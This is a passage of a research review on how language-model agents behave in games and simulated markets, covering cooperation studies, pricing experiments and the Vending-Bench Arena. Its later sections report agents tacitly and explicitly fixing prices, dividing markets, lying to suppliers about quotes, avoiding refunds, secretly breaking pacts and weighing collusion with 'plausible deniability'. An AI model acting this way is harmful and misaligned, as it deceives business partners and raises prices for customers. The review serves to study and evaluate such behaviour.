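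Wording had a large effect on the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken stories, the rate of socially best outcomes fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. The drop was 15 to 30 points for some models, including GPT-5 models, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o hardly changed. Given only the payoffs and no story, models chose defection, the equilibrium choice, in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. Abstract matrix games may therefore overstate how selfishly a model would act in a situation described in ordinary language. Tests that use only stories may understate it for an agent that manages prices or budgets, because that agent works with explicit numbers.

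The researchers also tried five changes to the rules, such as contracts, side payments and a mediator. All five raised the rate of socially best outcomes, by between 3 points (contracts) and 31 points (the mediator). But the researchers made these changes only by adding sentences to the prompt. The mediator's sentence said that a respected expert had recommended a particular action, and the researchers always made that the good action, so the 31-point gain mostly measures how readily models take advice.

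In chicken, head-on crashes rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Each player read that the other had committed to swerve, and a player who believes that does best by driving straight. An enforced contract would have made those crashes impossible, so the result is weak evidence about how real contracts would work. It is an example of how assurances that nobody enforces can lead to worse outcomes.

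A single choice doesn't show how a model behaves when it interacts with the same agent repeatedly. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, many of them repeated, with neutral labels for the actions and points for the payoffs. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5 Nano had reached mutual cooperation in 49% of the prisoner's dilemma stories in GT-HarmBench, so a developer who saw only one of these tests would badly misjudge the model.

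Affonso also found that dispositions shift between model generations. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, though the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A company that upgrades its agent may therefore unintentionally change how the agent treats partners.

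Models that had behaved alike earlier in a ten-round game differed in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and in more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth. Gemini 3 Pro's defection in the last round fits its score of only 9% in the prisoner's dilemmas of GT-HarmBench, which are played once and so also leave no chance to retaliate. Testers would miss the difference between the models if they stopped before the end of an interaction or never told the model when it ends.

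### General ability and social skill

The comparison of 41 open models by Hu and colleagues suggests that these problems will not fade as models improve. The gap they found in models of about 8 billion parameters also appears in larger ones. Between the first generation of Qwen and Qwen2.5, the scores of models with about 72 billion parameters rose from 42% to 71% on general tasks, but only from 57% to 67% on questions about other people's beliefs and emotions. On joint planning, models of that size improved little or not at all, and LLaMA models got slightly worse between versions 3 and 3.1.

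Scores on the two sets of questions started from different levels, so comparing reductions in errors is fairer than comparing gains in percentage points. The larger Qwen models halved their errors on general tasks and cut those on social questions by about a quarter, so the gap is real but smaller than it looks in percentage points. Across all 41 models, higher general scores went with higher planning scores, but with diminishing returns and so much scatter that a model's general score was a poor predictor of how well it would plan with others.

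Hu and colleagues tested only whether models could find the right answer. A model may also understand what would help and not do it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines 8,807 passages of reasoning that agents wrote before acting in an experiment where they could help one another without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 used terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position" 373 times, and the researchers concluded that the less cooperative models were withholding help on purpose. GPT-4.1-mini almost never reasoned that way but still did badly, through incompetence. Better general training could fix incompetence without stopping models from deliberately withholding help. Similarly, EuroSafeAI reports in a summary of its own work that reasoning models such as o1 were worse than ordinary ones at sustaining cooperation in games where players contribute to a common pool.

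### One word of communication and a bad set of lessons

A developer can change what agents read without changing their weights. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) compares two ways of doing this: letting agents send each other a message, and giving them lessons from earlier games.

Four different models first played a stag hunt together. They never cooperated without communication, but cooperated 96.7% of the time when each could send a single word before choosing. Groups made up of two pairs from the same model families cooperated 52.2% of the time without communication and 100% with it. Messages work well in a stag hunt because agents have no reason to lie. An agent that says it will hunt the stag does best if the others believe it and it keeps its word.

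Communication had worse results in a public goods game, where four players choose how many tokens to put into a pool that is multiplied and shared out, and can then spend tokens to punish each other. When the pool was multiplied by 1.6, communication raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184 tokens to 128, because other players exploited and punished agents that announced cooperative intentions. With a multiplier of 4, contributions rose from 55% to 100% and payoffs rose slightly. However, if four players share the pool equally, a multiplier of 4 gives each player back every token they put in, so contributing costs nothing and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

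For the lessons, Madmoun and Lahlou put agents through a curriculum of three short games, starting with prisoner's dilemmas, before a ten-round public goods game with punishment. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote strategic advice, which went into the agents' next prompts. The payoffs in the final game were:

| Preparation | Average payoff (tokens) |
|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
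| One short public goods game | 199.0 |
| The same games in random order | 182.0 |
| Full curriculum | 153.6 |
| Full curriculum with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full curriculum lowered the agents' payoff by 27.4%. Madmoun and Lahlou call the main cause "learned pessimism". Defecting is rational in a very short prisoner's dilemma, and the agents carried that conclusion into a longer game where cooperation could have benefited them. One agent, citing its earlier lessons, decided to defect from the first round to avoid being the only cooperator. Such reasoning appeared in 62% of the passages the researchers coded.

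The agents in the last row of the table went through the same sequence of games, but their lessons were bland reminders, such as to consider the options carefully. Pessimistic reasoning fell below 5%, and payoffs were higher than with no preparation. So the damage came from the written advice, not the sequence of games. Madmoun and Lahlou did not test a curriculum that began with coordination games, or lessons written by people, so their results don't show whether a good curriculum would help. The drop from 211.7 to 199.0 after one short game is small enough to be chance.

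The notes that deployed agents save for one another could do similar damage. An accurate note about one hostile supplier could lead all of a company's agents to treat every supplier as hostile, though a person who read the notes might notice the mistake.

### From varied partners to cooperation

The agents in that curriculum learned from advice. Weis and colleagues at Google asked whether agents could instead learn to identify what kind of partner they face, and whether selfish agents with that skill would end up cooperating. They trained agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with 100 rounds per game. In each round, both players got 1 point if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 points and the cooperator lost 1.

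Each learning agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent saw only the moves and rewards so far and was not told which kind of partner it had.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods. One was naive multi-agent learning with a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the other, which they call predictive policy improvement, a network learns to predict upcoming moves and rewards. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and then chooses action a after history h with probability

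π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) · exp(β · Q(h, a)).

Here p is the network's prediction of what the agent would normally do, Q is the total reward in the simulations, and β sets how strongly reward counts. With the researchers' value of β = 0.01, a 10-point advantage in Q over the alternative raises an action's odds by only about 10%. But they retrained the network on the resulting games 30 times, so small shifts accumulated.

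With both methods, the agents converged to cooperation. This is surprising because naive learners in this game usually end up defecting, and neither method includes a term for influencing the partner's learning. To find out why, Weis and colleagues rebuilt the process in stages.

They first trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. The best reply differs between strategies, so the agent did well only if it could identify its partner early in the game. It learned to do this and switched to the best reply within a single game, without changing its weights.

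The agent's ability to adapt made it exploitable. The researchers froze the adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it, which learned extortion: making cooperation the partner's best option while keeping most of the benefit. With the standard method, the new agent earned about 1.25 points a round, more than the 1 point from mutual cooperation. With the predictive method, it earned about 0.9. But the agent trained with the standard method played irregularly and may have exploited quirks of that particular opponent.

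Finally, they trained two extortionists against each other, and both became more cooperative. Two of Press and Dyson's fixed extortion strategies would have locked each other into mutual defection. These agents can adapt within a game, and since extortion rewards a partner for cooperating, each responds to the other by cooperating more. Training then reinforces this change because it increases their rewards.

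In the full experiment, the fixed strategies keep the agents adaptive, which gives other learners an incentive to extort them, and the pressure from both sides moves the learners towards cooperation. Early in training, the agents already defected heavily against fixed partners that did not reciprocate, so they did not become generous in general.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, agents were told at the start of each game whether they faced a learner or a fixed strategy, and if fixed, which one. They no longer had to infer this from their partner's moves, and learners ended in mutual defection with each other. In the other, Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, so learners met only learners and again ended in mutual defection. For the predictive method, this also meant replacing the games on which the network was first trained, so either change could have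 caused its failure. The standard method, which had no such initial training, also failed.

In the final stage, when two extortionists trained with the standard method met only each other, they moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later collapsed into defection. Continued contact with varied partners may prevent this in the full experiment.

### Whether this carries over to language models

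These were small sequence models, each with a memory of 128 numbers and roughly 100,000 weights, trained from scratch on only the prisoner's dilemma. Weis and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger models, because large models already adapt in context and are trained on diverse material. No one appears to have published a direct replication on language models, so the case that the result extends to them has to rest on evidence about the separate parts of the process.

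Language models do not reliably find the best reply to a partner. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models in a game where six players each start with 40 units and pay into a pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. If each player pays a fair share of 20, the group reaches the target and each keeps 20. A player who pays nothing in a group that misses the target keeps 40(1 − p) on average, so reaching the target is worthwhile only when p is at least ½. Four of the models paid about 20 at every positive level of risk, and four of the five paid even when the risk was zero.

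Each of the five models also played 200 games with five scripted partners. The models played exactly optimally in only 186 of these 1,000 games, and in all 186 the optimal payment was the fair share, which they tended to pay anyway. They responded to their partners, but often crudely. For example, Qwen3-235B paid more when its partners paid nothing and the target was already out of reach.

Unclear instructions may partly explain this, because the standard prompt never told the models what to aim for. When Huynh and colleagues stated that only the player's own final cash mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's payments at zero risk fell from about 18 units to 0.3. They did not repeat the scripted games with that instruction, so those games may understate how well the models can adapt when they have a clear selfish goal.

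A model that reasons at length before each move comes closer to the adaptive agent in Weis's experiment. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model play 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds against fixed opponents. They interrupted its reasoning after every sentence to measure its estimate of the opponent's strategy and its intended move. The estimate usually settled before the choice of move did. When the opponent always cooperated, the model typically identified this by the middle of the game and began to defect. In one game it cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23.

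The model misidentified its opponent in almost half of the rounds it played against tit for tat. In 94.6% of those cases, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in the same reasoning and then changed its answer. It saw only the last ten rounds, and after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit for tat looks the same as an opponent that always defects. The only way to tell them apart is to risk cooperating once, which the model seldom did. Training against varied partners might teach it to do so more often.

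The evidence on extortion is less favourable to the idea. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters play against two extortionate and two generous fixed strategies. The three reasoning models cooperated on average 29 percentage points more with generous partners than with extortionate ones, and their games with extortionists mostly ended near mutual defection. Refusing to cooperate hurts both players, but it leaves an extortionist with nothing to gain. The two models without reasoning training barely distinguished between partners, and Llama-3.1-8B even cooperated more after its partner had exploited it, so a rival can exploit that model simply by defecting. A rival's training would not reward the patient extortion on which the path to cooperation depends in either case.

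Jung and colleagues changed this behaviour with a one-sentence reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. The reminder widened the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation with generous partners and its cooperation with extortionate ones from 53 to 80 points. Cooperation with extortionists still collapsed quickly, so looking further ahead made the model a better partner without making it easier to extort.

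Experiments that train language models have tested other parts of the question. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained agents that learned to exploit a partner or lead it to cooperate, but the partner learned through changes to its weights, not within a conversation. Piche and colleagues trained naive learners only against copies of themselves, and the learners became greedy, as the account by Weis and colleagues would predict for agents that never meet varied partners. An obvious next experiment is to repeat that training with half of the games against random scripted players and see whether the greed disappears.

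Even if it did, deployed language models differ from the small networks in two ways that could undo the effect. First, they can often identify their partners. EuroSafeAI describes a 2025 study in which models reliably recognised from conversation other models of their own family and of prominent families such as GPT and Claude. When Weis's agents knew what kind of partner they had, cooperation collapsed. Second, language models can make use of knowing when a game will end. Weis and colleagues used a fixed length of 100 rounds because their networks were too small to make much use of this, but a model like Gemini 3 Pro, which defects as soon as retaliation becomes impossible, would be able to.

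## Pricing experiments and collusion

Sellers that cooperate to keep prices high, like the two petrol stations described earlier, harm their customers. Pricing experiments therefore test whether agents will cooperate in ways that harm outsiders. Researchers compare the agents' prices with the price that competition would produce and the price that a single owner of all the firms would choose.

### What a high price is worth

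Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them 10 a unit. In each round, 100 customers want one unit each and will pay up to 20. They buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices match. If both charge 20, each sells 50 units and makes a profit of 500. A price of 20 is the monopoly price, which maximizes the sellers' combined profit.

A seller that cuts its price to 19.99 gets all 100 customers and earns 999. The other seller has the same incentive, so they keep undercutting each other until the price is within a penny or two of 10, where a further cut gains nothing. This competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

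| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the price at 20 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Undercut once, then face a price war | 999 | about 0 | about 0 | about 999 |

Undercutting pays if there is only one round, but a patient seller that expects undercutting to start a lasting price war earns more by holding its price. If both sellers hold their prices without an agreement, they are colluding tacitly, and their customers pay 2,000 a round instead of about 1,000.

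If the products differ, some customers will stay with a slightly more expensive seller, so even the competitive price is above cost. A seller also gains less by undercutting a rival, because only some of the rival's customers will switch.

### The GPT-4 experiment

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes an experiment that much of the later work builds on. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. Each agent saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, but it did not know the demand formula or that its rival was a language model. The agents could not send messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation.

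The model had no memory between rounds, so each agent ended each round by writing down its plans and insights, which the software copied into the agent's next prompt.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability", and the second reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the second version, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. With the first, prices were substantially higher and profits were close to a monopolist's. The reminder gave the agents no new information, since agents without it also answered, when asked, that lower prices increase sales.

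When the researchers gave each of the two agents a different wording, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the reminder charged less than its rival and earned more. According to the theory, a further instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones should have weakened collusion, but it made almost no difference, and the average price was 1.685.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then went back to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and ran the round again. Across 3,024 such reruns, the agent's price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both tests erased the agent's other notes, so the difference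 must come from what the sentences said. The notes influenced prices, but these effects are small compared with the 0.22 by which even the lower-priced group exceeded the competitive price.

The agents also retaliated, though mildly. Under the wording that led to higher prices, a seller tended to lower its price by about 0.01 in the round after its rival cut by 0.10, and eventually by about 0.02 if the cut lasted. By the study's demand formula, a seller whose rival charges 1.92 does best by charging about 1.66, which raises its profit from 33.75 to about 41. If rivals responded to large cuts in the same proportion as small ones, the rival would lower its price only to about 1.87, and the undercutter would still earn about 39. Responses to large cuts may have been harsher than the average suggests. If they were not, the agents held back from undercutting to avoid a price war that their rivals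 would not have started.

### What newer models do

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with GPT-5.2, a model several generations newer, set to high reasoning effort. They used the prompt wording that had produced the higher prices. GPT-5.2 still charged more than the competitive price. Its average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but profits rose only about 40% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If both sellers had always charged 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5 rather than the actual 27.2, so prices must have varied a good deal between sellers or runs.

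DeepSeek-V3.1 colluded less when Garra (2026) ran the same experiment on it in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. The wording again affected prices, but even with the version that led to higher prices, only 5% of runs went above the monopoly price. With the reminder about undercutting, the average price fell below the competitive price.

Identical products are a harder test, because the cheaper seller takes every customer. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that ordinary learning algorithms usually compete in such a market. Excluding one algorithm, 20 of 21 pairings ended near the competitive price, although some needed millions of rounds. Language-model agents reached very different prices depending on how the researchers set them up. Agents that chose a price every round, after reading the raw record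 of both sellers' prices, kept prices so high that customers received only 15% of the total gains from trade. Agents that updated their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds, from a summary of their own results, competed until customers received 95%.

To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agent gave probabilities for several prices instead of a single price. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the increase over the competitive price, as did summarising the history. All the changes together reduced the increase to 13% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. These figures are rough because each version had five runs and results varied widely between them. Even so, an auditor who read only the prompt and the name of the model could miss settings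 that greatly affect what customers pay.

Hiding rivals' prices does not always prevent high prices. In one run, an agent that could not see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices still attracted customers. It followed the rival's price upward, usually staying slightly cheaper, and took 71% of the profit in the last 100 rounds. Prices also stayed high in runs with GPT-5.6 Terra. Without reasoning, two agents charged the maximum in almost every round and split the profit equally. With reasoning, the price was nearly as high, but one agent took 96% of the profit. Each result comes from a single run, so it is unclear how often these outcomes occur.

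### Dividing markets by quantity

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price, so colluding firms hold back output to raise the price. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, GPT-4 agents held back output against each other but not against simple programmed rivals. They produced as little as half the equilibrium amount, and prices in most of the nine runs averaged between 10% and 80% above the equilibrium level.

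The researchers argue that this was strategy, not incompetence. The agents also had to decide how much to invest in lowering their costs, and they stayed close to the best choice. And if both agents had switched at any point to the best reply to each other's last move, output would have returned to equilibrium within about three rounds. The investment choices are weaker evidence than they look, because the best choice was always to invest the maximum allowed, which an agent could get right without understanding its rival. The agents' good results against the programmed rivals are better evidence that they could optimise.

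The study also included five firms of unequal size, with market shares from 35% down to 5%. In all three runs, the four larger firms held back output and the smallest produced more than its equilibrium amount. Prices were still 12% to 32% above equilibrium. The smallest firm's profit was sometimes over twice its equilibrium level, since it benefited from the high price without helping to maintain it.

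Firms that sell several products can also collude by staying out of each other's markets. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, gave two firms two products and told them to maximise long-run profit. Each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the reverse was true for its rival. By the study's formulas, a firm's options are:

| Situation | Price of each product | Firm's profit per round |
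|---|---|---|
| Both firms compete in both products | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Each firm makes only its cheaper product | 70 | 1,800 |
| One firm re-enters the other's market for a round | 70 and 60 | 2,000 |

In a run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the market completely, and no firm re-entered a market it had left. Re-entering gains a firm 200 for one round but risks a return to competition, which would cost it 356 in every later round. One agent's notes included a reminder to watch for retaliation if it expanded. The buyers' gain from trade was 27% lower than under competition.

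Many of the six models that Lin and colleagues tested divided the market, but only a few restricted production enough to harm buyers. Specialising lets each firm make what it can make more cheaply, so it is not harmful in itself. But the cost difference does not seem to fully explain the division, because GPT-4.1 agents still divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it mentioned that making little or none of a product could be worthwhile.

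### When agents can talk

In a pricing game that Anthropic reported in August 2026, three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which seller covered which niche. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Models have also formed cartels when running rival businesses in a longer simulation.

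Without the private channel, the agents still used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices do not prove it, because competing sellers with the same product and costs would also charge the same price, just above cost. The price level would settle the question, but Anthropic did not publish it. The minimum prices are much clearer evidence because the agents stated what they were doing. A private channel removes the hardest part of tacit collusion, which is reaching a common understanding.

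### How far the results carry over

Most of these experiments use two copies of the same model with the same instructions. Real sellers differ, and Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much that matters. Their "patient" agents had instructions to value future profits, while "short-sighted" agents were to maximise profit in the current round only. The figures show average prices relative to the competitive price:

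| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion parameters | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| Two patient, one unable to see its rival's prices | +7% | +42% |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |
| Three patient | +36% | not tested |
| Four patient | +11% | not tested |
| Five patient | +3% | not tested |

For the DeepSeek agents, a difference in either patience or information removed more than half of the price increase. Pairing a DeepSeek agent with Q-learning, an older kind of pricing algorithm, left prices only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Making one of the DeepSeek agents smaller barely lowered prices, because the smaller agent learned to follow the larger one. But GPT-5-mini agents that differed in patience or information still charged at least 36% above the competitive level, so the "fragility" in the paper's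 title describes the older DeepSeek model better.

Having more sellers does not guarantee lower prices. Three DeepSeek agents raised prices further than two did, and in a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four agents selling identical products reached the maximum price and stayed there.

The simulated markets are also much simpler than real ones. Demand usually follows one fixed formula, firms don't run out of stock, and no new firms enter. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random and when one firm's product was better. New competitors may matter more. In Garra's experiments, adding a seller that priced at random lowered prices more than a warning or simulated fines did.

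Keppo and colleagues note that there is little public data on companies' use of language models for pricing because the practice is so recent. The closest field evidence they cite is a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, which found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. Those algorithms were not language models, but the finding suggests that collusion can persist under real demand and that a single seller using a different pricing method may prevent it.

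### Collusion or similar reasoning

Two copies of a model may charge the same high price only because they reason alike. Anthropic found that agents built on the same model often make identical choices even when they have many options, to the point of giving their short stories the same title. If each agent has independently concluded that 1.79 is a sensible price, neither is avoiding a price cut because it expects the other to retaliate.

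The results for GPT-5-mini partly support this explanation. Its patient pairs charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price of 1.92, so they would both have earned more by charging less. Its short-sighted pairs charged 1.05, which is too low even for a seller that cares only about the current round. When Keppo and colleagues told patient pairs to avoid collusion, the price fell to 1.04, close to cost. Sellers skilled at colluding or competing would not set such prices. The model seems to have taken its instructions as a hint about whether to charge a lot or a little.

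In experiments by Bichler and colleagues, agents charged considerably less when they could not see the rival's price. Agents that merely had a habit of overcharging would have charged about the same either way, so similar reasoning does not explain everything. When agents had raw histories and could see the rival's prices, 96% to 99% of their written explanations discussed the rival's behaviour, compared with 3% to 6% when they had summaries and the rival's prices were hidden. Written explanations may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but here they changed together with the prices.

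A more decisive experiment would pair models from different developers, force one to cut its price, and measure whether the other retaliates strongly enough to make the cut unprofitable. Customers pay the same whatever causes high prices, as Keppo and colleagues argue, but the remedy may differ. Hiding rivals' prices makes retaliation harder but would do little about sellers that all follow the same mistaken advice.

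### Competition law without an agreement

The cause also matters legally. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, bans agreements between sellers to avoid competition. Judge Richard Posner, whom Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski (2025) quoted in a talk on their research, pointed out that it places no duty on them to compete. The minimum prices in Anthropic's game at least look like an agreement, although the agents made it, not their principals. Agents that only read posted prices and respond to them have not agreed to anything. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* describes this as a gap in antitrust law, which traditionally looks for human intent and an explicit agreement. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" for their results because "collusion" has a specific meaning in competition law.

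US enforcement in 2026 has addressed part of the problem. The Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targets the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms. The settlement could stop companies from pooling private data through a shared pricing agent, but the agents in most of these experiments needed only public prices. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, said in 2026 that a company cannot have a serious compliance programme if none of its staff understand its pricing technology. "'The model did it' is not compliance," he added, in remarks that Fish and colleagues quote.

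Asking the model whether it would collude is not enough to meet that standard. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller into collusion, and the answer was no, even though GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiment.

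## Agents running rival businesses in Vending-Bench Arena

A model's own answer about whether it would collude is a poor guide to what it would do, so the company Andon Labs gives models simulated businesses to run and records their behavior. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several agents each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. Agents in most pricing experiments choose only a price or a quantity, but here they also bargain with suppliers, receive refund requests from customers and exchange emails with their rivals. Anderson found that the arena was the only multi-agent test in laboratories' published safety documents, apart from some basic capability tests of Claude Opus 5.

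### How the test works

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player test that the arena builds on. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its vending machine. If it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. It looks for suppliers online, orders by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, honest ones bargain hard, and even a trusted one can go out of business. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

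The agent is told that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. BusinessDay reports that the round with Claude Opus 4.6 included an instruction to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance.

In the arena, agents may also trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores each on its own balance. TechFeed reports that in the July 2026 round, the agents knew their rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms, so they could not tell which model each rival was. They could report misconduct to management. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every report received the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and no action followed.

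### Cartels and lies, model by model

Arena balances depend on the rivals, so the balances below come from the single-player test, where Andon Labs averages five or six runs. The other columns summarise conduct reported by Andon Labs or in news accounts of its tests, mostly in the order of the tests.

| Model | Average balance | Collusion with rivals | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Yes |
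| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Refused | None found |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | Yes, less often | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | In all six games | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor | None found |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None reported | None found |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Refused | Yes |
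| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | None found | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | None found | Yes |

Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing cartel, according to Claude World, a website that summarised the results. It falsely told one supplier that it ordered exclusively from them, and got a 40% price cut. Its review of the year listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies. Opus 4.7 behaved similarly. In April, Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) relayed a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 in the arena with clean tactics. Altman was praising his own product, but Andon Labs later confirmed that the competing prices GPT-5.5 cited to suppliers were real.

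Opus 4.8, released in May, still joined some cartels, but it no longer showed the earlier deception and made much less profit. Fable 5 partly returned to the earlier behavior. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how it lied to a supplier about a lower quote from a competitor, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In five arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 started every cartel but finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join cartels, while GPT-5.5 never did.

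Fable 5 was unusually explicit about what it was doing. It ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It also refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an act, not how much harm it does. One refusal is weak evidence for that, and a simpler explanation is that writers condemn fraud more uniformly than hard bargaining.

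### A price floor and a broken promise

In the July round, Opus 5 competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Once the agents learned that they would all be selling on the same busy street in San Francisco, they started coordinating prices. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

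As with the two sellers described earlier, undercutting pays only until the rival responds, so the gain depends on how soon the rival notices. Suppose two machines sell the same drink, which costs their operators $1 a can, and 60 customers a day buy from whichever is cheaper. If both keep to an agreed minimum of $2, each sells 30 cans and earns $30 a day. A machine that drops its price to $1.90 sells all 60 and earns $54, a gain of $24 a day. If the rival then starts a price war that brings both down to $1.10, each earns $3 a day, $27 less than at $2. If the rival notices after one day, one day of price war wipes out the gain. If it takes a week, the machine that undercut has gained $168, enough to cover six days of price war.

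An agent that breaks a truce therefore gains a lot by hiding it, and Opus 5 did so. *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir, amenazar* (Miranda, 2026) describes a game in which Opus 5 promised Kimi K3 that their pact would last all year. It secretly broke the pact after 12 days and waited another week before admitting it. In another game, it emailed a proposal to end the price war while planning further price cuts on its most profitable products. Across all the games, Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

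These counts are hard to interpret as a measure of harm. Breaking a promise to keep prices high is dishonest towards the rival, but customers gain from it. The cartels are a clearer problem. Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six of its arena games. At one point it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, then proposed dividing the products between the sellers instead, reasoning that this would not be an anticompetitive agreement. Competition law treats dividing a market between rivals as a cartel too. When Opus 5 acted as a wholesaler, it offered discounts to rivals that kept to its retail prices. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself proposed a price floor, refused the offer and repeatedly reported Opus 5 to the management for price-fixing.

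According to TechFeed, Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both results can be true, because an audit that averages over many kinds of task can miss how a model behaves when it competes for profit.

### Newer models lie without colluding

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports September results from four arena games in which the three models competed against each other. None of them colluded, though Opus 5.5 considered it about thirty times and rejected it each time. All three lied to suppliers.

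Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number. Opus 5.5 told several lies by this standard. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and claimed that its last distributor had charged the resulting amounts.

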